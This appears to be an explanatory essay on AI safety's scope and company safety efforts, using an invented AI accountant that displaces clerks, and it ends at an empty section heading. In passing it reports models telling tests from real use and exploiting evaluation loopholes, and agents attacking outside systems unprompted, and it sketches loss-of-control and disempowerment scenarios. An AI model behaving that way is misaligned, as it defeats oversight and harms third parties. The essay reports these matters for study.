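# Do AI Companies Pay Enough Attention to Safety, and Should Safety Include Job Loss?

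## What is the dispute about?

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. A few companies build the most powerful systems, and people inside and outside these companies disagree about whether the companies take safety seriously enough. They also disagree about what safety includes. Some people consider an AI system safe if it works properly, resists criminals and stays under human control. Others say it also should not put large numbers of people out of work.

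People often argue about two questions at once: which harms count as safety problems (scope), and whether AI companies do enough about the harms that count (sufficiency).

To see the difference, suppose a company builds an AI accountant that keeps ledgers, reconciles bank statements and prepares tax returns with fewer mistakes than the people who used to do this work. It refuses to fake invoices, withstands attempts to break into it, and stops when a manager tells it to. Outside auditors spend months looking for a serious fault and find none. Large employers buy it, and over two years they dismiss 10,000 bookkeepers and accounts clerks.

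An auditor who spent months testing an AI accountant would call it safe without hesitation. A clerk who lost her job to it might find that answer bizarre. They could agree on every fact, including the error rate and the number of dismissals, and more testing still would not settle their disagreement, because it is about which of these facts the word "safety" should cover.

### Which companies people mean

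A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, while older AI programs usually did a single job. Training, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of frontier companies small.

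The companies mentioned most often are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact, on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the pact makes self-regulation the official American response to a series of safety failures. Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips the others use to train their models, also signed. There is no official list of which companies belong in this group. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also train large general-purpose models, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

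The employers who bought the AI accountant are customers of a frontier AI company, or of a firm that built on its models. The company that made the system dismissed nobody, which matters for whether AI safety should include job loss.

### What can go wrong

Bengio and colleagues, guided by more than 100 experts, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Dividing these risks further, into five kinds of harm, makes the dispute easier to follow.

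The plainest risk is malfunction, where a system fails at its job by making up information, writing faulty code or giving bad advice. An AI accountant that invented a receipt would be an example. Malfunctions are more dangerous in agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

Misuse happens when someone intentionally uses a working system to do harm. A fraudster might get the AI accountant to disguise stolen money. Criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail, and researchers worry about much worse. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological or chemical weapons.

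Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. They class it as a malfunction, but it is listed separately here because so much of the argument depends on it. The AI accountant would be an example if it copied itself onto other machines and kept moving money after its owners had tried to shut it down. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, or of people permanently losing control of AI. Either misuse or loss of control could lead to such a catastrophe.

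Some harms fall on individual users. "AI companion" apps, which offer conversation and a kind of friendship, have tens of millions of users, and a small share of those users show patterns of increased loneliness and less social contact. At work, a senior accountant who signs whatever the AI accountant produces may lose the habit of checking it, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

Societal harm arises from how people use AI across a whole society, even when each system works as intended. One example is labour displacement, in which workers lose jobs, hours or entry routes into a profession because AI does the tasks they did. Bengio and colleagues list labour market effects among their systemic risks, which they define as risks that result from widespread deployment. This is why the auditors in the invented case missed the 10,000 clerks when they examined the system and found nothing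 wrong with it. Each office that used the system cut only a few jobs, but so many offices used it that the harm reached a social scale.

Technical safety is work on the AI system itself, to make it reliable, hard to misuse and controllable. It also deals with some of the harm to users. It does nothing for the clerks, and may even make things worse for them. Employers dismissed 10,000 people because the AI accountant was so good, and would have hesitated to hand their books to one that invented receipts.

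Institutions that deal with AI risk define the scope of safety differently. Bengio and colleagues include jobs in a report with "safety" in its title. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also covers employment, but under "social cognition and structural risks", separate from catastrophic and existential risks. It rates the effects on employment as still emerging, with limited harm so far that accumulates over time. For catastrophic risk, it finds little real-world exposure and evidence that comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement, so both sides of the dispute over scope are arguing largely about the future.

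The White House accord is much narrower. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how far a system pursues the aims its developers and users intend), with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and a board committee should oversee the whole process. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, concerns employment. At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The AI accountant does work as intended, so it would pass all four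 layers.

### Why "enough" depends on what counts

Suppose the maker of the AI accountant spends a fifth of its budget on testing, security and oversight, has no technical failures, and spends nothing on the people its product replaces. People who agree on these facts could still disagree about the company's safety record. The record is strong if safety means only technical safety, but if safety includes job loss, the company has spent nothing on the biggest harm its product did.

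Whether including job loss in safety makes AI companies look better or worse depends on what "enough" means. If a company does enough only when it deals adequately with every harm that counts, adding job loss can only make the standard harder to meet, and a company that neglects loss of control fails either way. But people also judge companies by overall measures, such as the share of the budget that goes to safety, and a wider scope can raise that share. If the maker of the AI accountant gave money to retrain bookkeepers and counted it as safety spending, its safety share would rise without any more work on security. The percentage a company spends on safety therefore means little without a definition of safety.

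### What "attention" can mean

"Attention" is just as slippery, and critics and companies often talk past each other because they measure different things by it.

Paying attention to safety can mean giving it resources, such as money, staff, and research compute (the computing power a company uses to develop models rather than serve customers). For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company has always given a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. That phrase could mean a twentieth or a half.

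Attention can also mean making promises, such as those in safety frameworks and the accord, and keeping them. But a company can keep a perfect record by promising little. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's September proposals relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its model development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries instead that the company can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. One proposal would place outside evaluators inside each company, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them.

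Another measure is results, meaning the harm that does or doesn't happen. Most people care about this most, but it is the hardest measure to interpret. A year without an accident may reflect care, luck, or nobody looking. Tests help less than one would hope. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a clean result for the AI accountant might partly measure how well it recognises an audit. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) adds that newer models reveal less about how they reach their answers, while companies run thousands of agents at a time, which makes it very hard for anyone to review them as they work.

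A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The maker of the AI accountant could employ hundreds of safety researchers, follow its framework in full and still release a system that empties a client's bank account. With only three researchers, it could still avoid such a failure by luck.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from struggling to write a single line of working code to writing most of the big AI companies' software. In September he wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. As a second reason for alarm, he said that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. There are also early signs of weaker demand for young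 workers in some occupations.

AI companies also have strong financial reasons to move fast. Mills cites an estimate from the bank Goldman Sachs that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years, and the companies at the frontier have to earn that back by staying ahead of one another. In its leaked prospectus, the document a company prepares for investors before selling shares to the public, Anthropic set out a path to a value above $2 trillion. It also warned, Basu reports, that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

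Legal pressure is weak by comparison. A few jurisdictions have begun to require some safety practices by law, but most remain voluntary. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves, so much depends on what they choose to do.

### Who is arguing

Company leaders who say they balance caution and progress argue that careful firms should build AI because others will build it anyway. In Amodei's version, which he calls a "race to the top", a careful company can lead its competitors to adopt its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable but argues for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

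Critics who say the companies neglect catastrophic risk think this is far from enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that he does not believe companies can scale AI safely, and that they should stop putting their vast computing power into better models. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, researchers told Huo (2026) that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind.

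Other critics say societal harm gets too little attention, and some blame talk of catastrophe. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe AI could kill us will miss real risks such as economic destabilisation. That concern would extend to the 10,000 clerks.

Finally, some people think the worries are overstated, or that engineers can solve the problems without slowing down. Yann LeCun says he is not worried. He shared the Turing Award for his part in inventing deep learning, the method behind current AI, and now runs an AI company. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can, through willpower, work out how to scale the models safely.

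One poll gives partial evidence of how common each view is among researchers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites this 2024 poll of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Of these, 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. That counts against the idea that only companies with something to sell raise the alarm. It is weaker evidence on whether companies pay enough attention to safety, because wanting more research across the field does not show which company falls short, or by how much.

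The camps also overlap. In his September essay, for example, Amodei lists serious economic disruption as a risk alongside loss of control and misuse, and points readers to Anthropic's work on economic scenarios. He therefore seems to side with the clerk on scope. But the five principles for legislation that he proposed in November don't mention jobs. They are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

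## What has "AI safety" been taken to mean?

Ten years before Amodei listed economic disruption among the risks of AI, he was the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda. The paper used "safety" narrowly, to mean preventing accidents, or "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". A system might do damage on the way to its goal, or try something disastrous while learning by trial and error. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) points out that the 2016 paper treated protection against attackers as a separate field. The job losses caused by the AI accountant that replaced 10,000 clerks would not count as an accident under the 2016 definition.

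In an older and more ambitious use of the phrase, dating from the mid-2000s, people who talked about AI safety mostly had in mind artificial general intelligence, according to Lin and colleagues. They wanted this hypothetical system, which could match people at nearly any intellectual task, to share human values and stay under control. Engineers who stop programs from misbehaving and theorists who worry about the end of humanity have therefore long used the same term for different work. Neither use obviously covered hiring software that discriminates against women, or a bookkeeper losing her job to automation.

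### The quarrel of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders of the big AI companies signed it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) cites it among the texts that present concern about extinction as the field's defining feature.

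Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected in *Science* that year. They titled their article "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" to ask who gets to decide which harms count. In a passage that Fearnley and Habli (2025) quote in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Lazar and Nelson warned that, without checks, people use advanced digital technology to gain money and influence while democracy, justice and human rights suffer. They argued that nobody can make AI safe without also dealing with those risks.

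The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also asked for an "expansive" definition of AI safety. Besides accidents and misuse, it wanted to include structural harms, which come from changes to social, political or economic life, and upstream harms, such as poor working conditions for the people who help make AI.

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Its discussion paper for the summit sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Fearnley and Habli report that the societal harms included labour market disruption, bias and unfairness.

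Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, gave a speech in London on November 1, before she joined the summit. The White House (2023) told reporters that the speech was partly meant to define AI safety, and that she would urge other countries to address the "full spectrum" of risk, from possible catastrophes to the bias, discrimination and misinformation already doing harm. According to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI*, she said that concern about safety had to go beyond "existential" fears of cyberattacks and bioweapons. Like Lazar and Nelson, she asked for attention to people's rights and the quality of public information more than to jobs.

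The governments at the summit then signed the Bletchley Declaration, and readers disagreed about what it meant. Bengio and colleagues summarise it as naming "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, including misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity, and also recognising broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. That sounds like a fairly narrow use of "safety", with other concerns beside it. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, thought the signatories had stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the UN's development goals.

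Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. When the government introduced it, it listed "safety-relevant properties" that included a model's psychological effects, capacity to manipulate people, influence on democracy and biased outputs. In 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

Lin and colleagues want to reserve "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. They give the example of a message sent down a noisy line. A simple check number will reveal whether noise has garbled the message, which is a safety measure because the noise is accidental. But a forger can change the message and work out a new check number to match. Stopping the forger takes a secret key, which is a security measure. By these definitions, biased outputs, for example, would not naturally fall under the institute's new name, though the name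 alone doesn't determine what its staff work on.

### The case for counting every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad meaning of the term in detail. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The harm can be anything from an unfair loan decision to the end of civilisation.

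They care about the label because the boundaries of a field affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, how they set priorities and whom politicians call on as experts. Someone who studies biased software may not be consulted on a government's AI safety policy if her work isn't considered "AI safety".

Many safety researchers would probably accept the Safety Conception if asked. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that in practice the field often uses the Catastrophic Conception, which limits AI safety wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. They cite how people in the field describe it. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, said their main reason for creating it was that powerful AI with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. In 2021, researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined safety research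 with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". The quotations, which the philosophers selected, show that some influential people use the term in this narrow way, but a survey would be needed to show how common that is.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the Engineering Conception, on which work counts as AI safety if it uses the tools of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system can fail and estimating how likely each failure is. This view would exclude both philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

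They choose between these views by asking which concept of AI safety would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want a concept that explains why the field's core work belongs together and that helps reduce harm once people adopt it.

If AI safety covered only catastrophe, it would exclude much of the field's core work. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models. Research on making a model withstand attacks, or on what happens inside it when it answers a question, has no special connection to extinction. Small and large harms can also have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so it would be odd to assign the two problems to different fields.

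An even broader concept would be worse, they argue, because it would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and nothing would unify the projects it covered. But the Safety Conception leaves out justice for people AI has already harmed, research into uses of AI that would make good lives better, and questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare how well imaginary research communities would reduce harm. One chooses its projects, and the experts it sends to advise governments, purely by how much harm they can help prevent. Another considers only future catastrophes, so work on present harms automatically gets the lowest priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the community focused on catastrophes to prevent less harm, partly because it would miss lessons from smaller problems that also apply to larger ones.

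They also see a danger of gatekeeping. Two researchers could run the same experiment on a current model, but they would have to argue that the result will hold for future systems to get it accepted as safety work. In practice, only a researcher who already believes in the catastrophic story would bother. Companies could also exploit the narrow meaning by talking about distant catastrophes while resisting rules that would bind them now.

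People who worry about extinction may fear that a broadly defined field of AI safety would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, although they suspect that it doesn't.

This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because much of the conclusion follows from how the comparison is set up. A community that chooses from the whole list of projects can't do worse than one that chooses from half of it, as long as it chooses well. Real funders might choose badly, because to rank a study of hate speech against a study of machines that resist being switched off, they would have to compare a harm that people can observe today with one that nobody has seen. A group that agrees on its target might also get more done than one that must first argue about targets.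 The case about explanation is stronger, since it is based on what safety researchers do in their daily work.

The two philosophers conclude that research on social harms and research on catastrophes should appear at the same conferences, and that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They include economic harms among the social harms the field covers, so a study of how to reduce the harm to the 10,000 clerks would be AI safety research. But the Safety Conception is meant to classify research projects, not to test products or companies, so it doesn't imply that the AI accountant is unsafe or that its maker owes the clerks anything.

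### Has the word stretched?

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, try to explain how "safety" came to cover so much, rather than defend a definition of it. They borrow the idea of "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam coined in 2016 for the way words about harm gradually widen. One of his examples is bullying. In the 1970s researchers used the word for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. Later they applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single unintended act, which Haslam calls vertical creep. They also applied it to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or sending threats online, which he calls horizontal creep.

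Fearnley and Habli, who say the meaning of "safety" has widened, start from its definition in safety science, the discipline behind safety rules for cars, aircraft and nuclear plants. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. No useful system is free of risk, so somebody has to judge how much is acceptable, and the answer differs between industries. Harm means damage to human health, property or the environment, such as burns, broken bones, severe trauma, wrecked equipment and pollution.

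They have practical reasons for starting with this definition. Many people see AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering, and international standards for electronic systems and road vehicles already define safety this way. The definition is also unusually clear. The AI accountant clearly counts as safe, because a clerk who loses her salary has not been physically injured and no property has been damaged.

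Fearnley and Habli find that safety has gradually expanded from this baseline to include milder harms to health. Safety engineers used to worry about psychological damage only when it was severe. Researchers now propose to test chatbots for their effects on users' emotional wellbeing, and some want safety tests to cover offensive language. Part of the reason is that chatbots, unlike nuclear plants, can hold personal conversations with vulnerable people.

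The meaning of "safety" has also gradually widened to cover systemic injustice, including biased hiring and lending, damage to democracy and, in the British discussion paper, disrupted labour markets. A safety engineer would once have treated these harms to whole communities as secondary at most.

Fearnley and Habli also count existential risk as creep. This is surprising, because extinction would be the greatest imaginable harm to human health, so one might expect the baseline to include it. They count it as creep because the threat is speculative and distant, and because people who fear it also fear a loss beyond bodily harm, that of humanity's agency and its ability to create anything of value.

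This verdict depends heavily on the starting point. Worry about extinction is recent compared with the safety of cars and power stations. But it was there from the beginning in the mid-2000s discussions that Lin and colleagues describe, and concern about more ordinary accidents came later, in 2016. If a critic says that job loss has been smuggled into AI safety, a safety engineer could say the same about extinction. Creep describes how a word's meaning has moved, and Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the movement is progress overall.

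They do see benefits in a wider meaning. It encourages people who assess risks to look at the whole life of a system, including how people use it and how separate harms make one another worse. It may also improve safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers in the British nuclear industry began writing these more than sixty years ago. If "safe" could mean many things, the writer of a safety case has to spell out which harms she considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This benefit is slightly odd because it comes from people working around the word's vagueness, and they may do so only if somebody insists.

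If AI safety covers nearly every bad outcome, the people responsible for it have an impossible job and the term stops being useful. Fearnley and Habli quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who complained in 2024 that safety was becoming an umbrella term for almost every drawback of automation. He asked readers to imagine America's workplace safety agency dealing with discrimination and laid-off workers as well as physical injuries. Two years later he was warning that fear of killer AI distracts people from economic destabilisation. These positions are consistent, because someone can think job loss is a serious harm without wanting to classify it as a safety issue.

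Another problem is infighting. Some researchers resent the arrival of social justice in their field. Others work on reliable AI and don't want to be associated with movements concerned with existential risk, such as effective altruism, whose followers try to do the most good with limited resources. Fearnley and Habli also pass on a warning about "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini feared a similar tactic from companies that talk only about catastrophe, so companies could do this under either a broad or a narrow definition.

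### What safety researchers publish

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted papers to answer this question. They worried that people had come to see AI safety as a project to prevent human extinction. That view could drive away researchers with other motives, mislead the public, and make people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist all safety measures.

They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for work that combined terms for AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations, starting from 11 influential papers. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383, roughly one in seven, by the kind of risk each addressed.

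The largest of the eight groups, "noise and outliers", covers models that go wrong when data are mislabelled, corrupted or unusual, such as a classifier that fails on a blurred photograph. The second largest covers a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers, and the third covers systems whose designers misunderstood what the systems were supposed to do. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contains the few papers that treat existential risk directly, along with theoretical work on machines that rewrite their own code or resist correction. However, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put many papers on misaligned goals in a larger group about enforcing control.

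They conclude that most AI safety research continues older traditions of making technology reliable, and that the field should welcome people with many different motives. They say explicitly that work on existential risk should continue.

The count is good evidence against the idea that AI safety has only ever been about extinction. It is weaker evidence about the field today. The search ended on November 1, 2023, and mostly left out preprints, where much AI research first appears. It also left out the online forums where people discuss existential risk most. Because "robust" is a common word in statistics, the sample may include too many papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the gaps in coverage.

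None of the review's eight groups concerns job loss, but this is weak evidence about whether researchers think job loss should count as a safety issue. An economist who studied the 10,000 clerks is unlikely to have written about the need for safe algorithms, so the review would have excluded her paper.

### Where official texts draw the line

Governments have changed what they count as AI safety. The best example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The first edition, published in January 2025, included bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage and labour markets. The second, published in February 2026, kept labour markets but dropped the other four topics.

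This reverses the order one might expect from the quarrel of 2023, when bias was the critics' main example and jobs got much less attention. Bengio and colleagues chose to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, because the science there is most uncertain and policymakers most need help with it. They left broader concerns to others, including a United Nations scientific panel, but did not conclude that bias is harmless. They kept job loss because it depends on how capable AI becomes and because economists disagree widely about what will happen.

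The second edition has eight risk topics in its three categories, six of them under malicious use and malfunctions. The other two, the systemic risks, are effects on labour markets and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own choices and act on them. In the glossary, however, Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", which are the first two categories. They define systemic risks as arising from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". (European Union law uses "systemic risk" differently, for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models.) Under the glossary's definitions, a system that causes mass job loss can still be safe, even though the report covers job loss as a risk.

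The auditor and the clerk could both correctly quote this report in their favour. The auditor is asking whether a system is safe, while the clerk is asking whether people whose job is to prevent harm from AI should concern themselves with what happened to her. In ordinary English, the word "safety" covers both questions, and much of the argument about scope comes from people answering one when somebody has asked the other.

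The table below applies the main definitions to four kinds of harm. Where the people who wrote a definition did not discuss a harm, the entry follows from their wording.

| Meaning of "safety" | Bias | Harm to users | Job loss | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents ("Concrete Problems", 2016) | If poor design causes it | If poor design causes it | No | If an accident causes it |
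| Safety science baseline (Fearnley and Habli) | No | Only injury or severe trauma | No | No; they count it as creep |
| Catastrophic Conception | No | No | No | Yes |
| Safety Conception (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an economic harm | Yes |
| Avoiding unintended harm (Lin and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| UK summit discussion paper (2023) | Yes | Unclear | Yes, as a societal harm | Through loss of control |
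| Safety of a system, 2026 glossary (Bengio and colleagues) | If a malfunction causes it | Through misuse or malfunction | No | Through misuse or malfunction |
| Risks covered in the 2026 report (Bengio and colleagues) | No; dropped after 2025 | Yes | Yes, as a systemic risk | Through loss of control |

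## Should mass job loss count as a safety problem?

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that mass unemployment would do some harm. They disagree about whether people who work on AI safety should treat it as part of their work, and whether AI companies should be held responsible for it.

### Harm from failure and harm from success

The simplest argument for counting mass job loss as a safety problem is that AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI systems, and mass job loss would be a severe, foreseeable harm caused by AI. Preventing it would therefore be part of AI safety, even if no system malfunctioned. The position paper *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) goes further and suggests that the disruption of people's working lives may be the greatest immediate risk from AI, partly because automation could move faster than society can adapt.

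Opponents reply that safety work means preventing harm from failure, where a system does something its makers and users didn't want, as when the AI accountant invents a receipt. Job loss is harm from success, because the system does exactly what its buyers wanted and other people suffer for it. On that definition, job loss is not a safety problem, and the obvious engineering fix for the 10,000 clerks would be to make the AI accountant worse at its job.

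The distinction is real, but it doesn't justify leaving job loss out, because people already count some harms from systems that work as intended as safety problems. When a chatbot writes a persuasive letter for a fraudster, it has done what its user asked, and people call that misuse. Safety engineers also count pollution as a harm, and a coal-fired power station pollutes the air even when it works properly.

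In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse hides how technologies create risk by changing people's surroundings and incentives. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) quotes them and calls such risks "structural", but lists these risks as a part of responsible development separate from safety.

Economists call harm to bystanders an externality. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) applies the term whenever an AI system affects people who haven't agreed to it and whom the beneficiary doesn't compensate. The paper distinguishes "direct" alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from "social" alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. The AI accountant has direct alignment because it serves the offices that bought it, but nobody consulted the clerks whose work it affects.

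But this definition of an externality may be too broad. A bakery that sells better bread takes customers from its neighbour without asking or paying. Economists usually treat losses from competition differently from pollution, because other people gain much of what the neighbour loses. If losses from competition counted as a safety problem, almost every useful invention would be a safety hazard. Counting the clerks' losses therefore requires a further reason, such as how fast the losses come or how many people they affect at once.

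Whether a harm comes from AI failing or succeeding matters more for who will act on it, because companies have commercial reasons to fix failures and hardly any to fix harms from success. A company that stops its AI accountant from inventing receipts pleases its customers. To protect clerks' jobs, it would have to charge those customers more or sell them less. Someone other than these companies probably has to watch for harms from success, though it needn't be a safety engineer.

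### What developers know

A second argument for counting job loss as a safety problem is that people who can foresee a severe harm better than anyone else have some duty to warn of it or prepare for it. AI developers see new models before the public does, and they can see what customers use current ones for. So they should treat job loss as one of their safety responsibilities.

The argument's weak point is its claim that developers foresee job loss best. They know most about what their models can do, but job loss also depends on how AI affects the economy. Hall (2026), in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become. He also draws on work by economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, who describe a job as a bundle of tasks. An office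 job may survive because it includes some tasks that AI can't do, even if AI does several others well, while a simpler job with fewer tasks disappears first.

The maker of the AI accountant knows that its product can reconcile a bank statement, but not whether an office will dismiss its clerks or give them other work. The maker also has a reason to exaggerate job losses, since predicting that a product will replace workers helps sell it to employers who want to cut their wage bills.

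This supports a limited duty for AI companies. Hall, of Stanford's business school, wants them to supply usage data, indicators of displacement, and triggers that would start a policy automatically once an indicator passed a set level. That would help governments anticipate job loss, but it wouldn't make the companies responsible for preventing it.

### How losing work could mean losing control

Someone who thinks AI safety should cover only catastrophes might still have to include job loss, if enough of it could cause one. Ordinary people have some control over governments and economies because both need their work. AI may end that need, and people would then lose their influence, perhaps permanently. Almost anyone would call a permanent loss of human control a catastrophe, so preventing mass job loss, or preparing for it, would be part of preventing catastrophe.

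Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, work this out in detail. They ask why economies, states and cultures serve human wants as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The rest is easy to overlook because nobody has seen the world without it: these systems stop working unless people take part. A ruler who cares nothing for his subjects still needs farmers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this protection step by step:

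1. Firms replace workers. AI works without rest, and a company can copy it for the price of the computing power, so firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes people even less competitive.
2. Households lose wages, and with them their influence over what the economy produces. Payment for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell coffee because people who want coffee earn money.
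3. States stop depending on their citizens. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which is partly why they educated them and gave them rights. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to do either.
4. People lose their last resorts. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and the crowd can overthrow a government. Automated weapons and surveillance make both less likely.
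5. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, while AI systems produce more of the news, stories and companionship that shape what people want.

Gradual disempowerment could harm a whole civilisation without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. The harm could come from every system successfully doing what its operator asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems would not prevent it.

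They describe two ways it could end. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of the worse outcome, running from AI capability through widespread use and job loss to people who can't meet their basic needs.

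Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If that is right, good wages today give little reassurance about future wages, and the theory is hard to test before it is too late for the result to be useful.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI and gave the money to people who lost their jobs, those people would depend on the state's goodwill, while the state would no longer depend on their work. They compare this to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens.

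*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass a tax on AI soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It overstates the case by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is a better example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, a state that keeps its citizens fairly comfortable without letting them choose their rulers. Norway is a stable democracy despite its large oil income, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens' wages.

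### What the critics say

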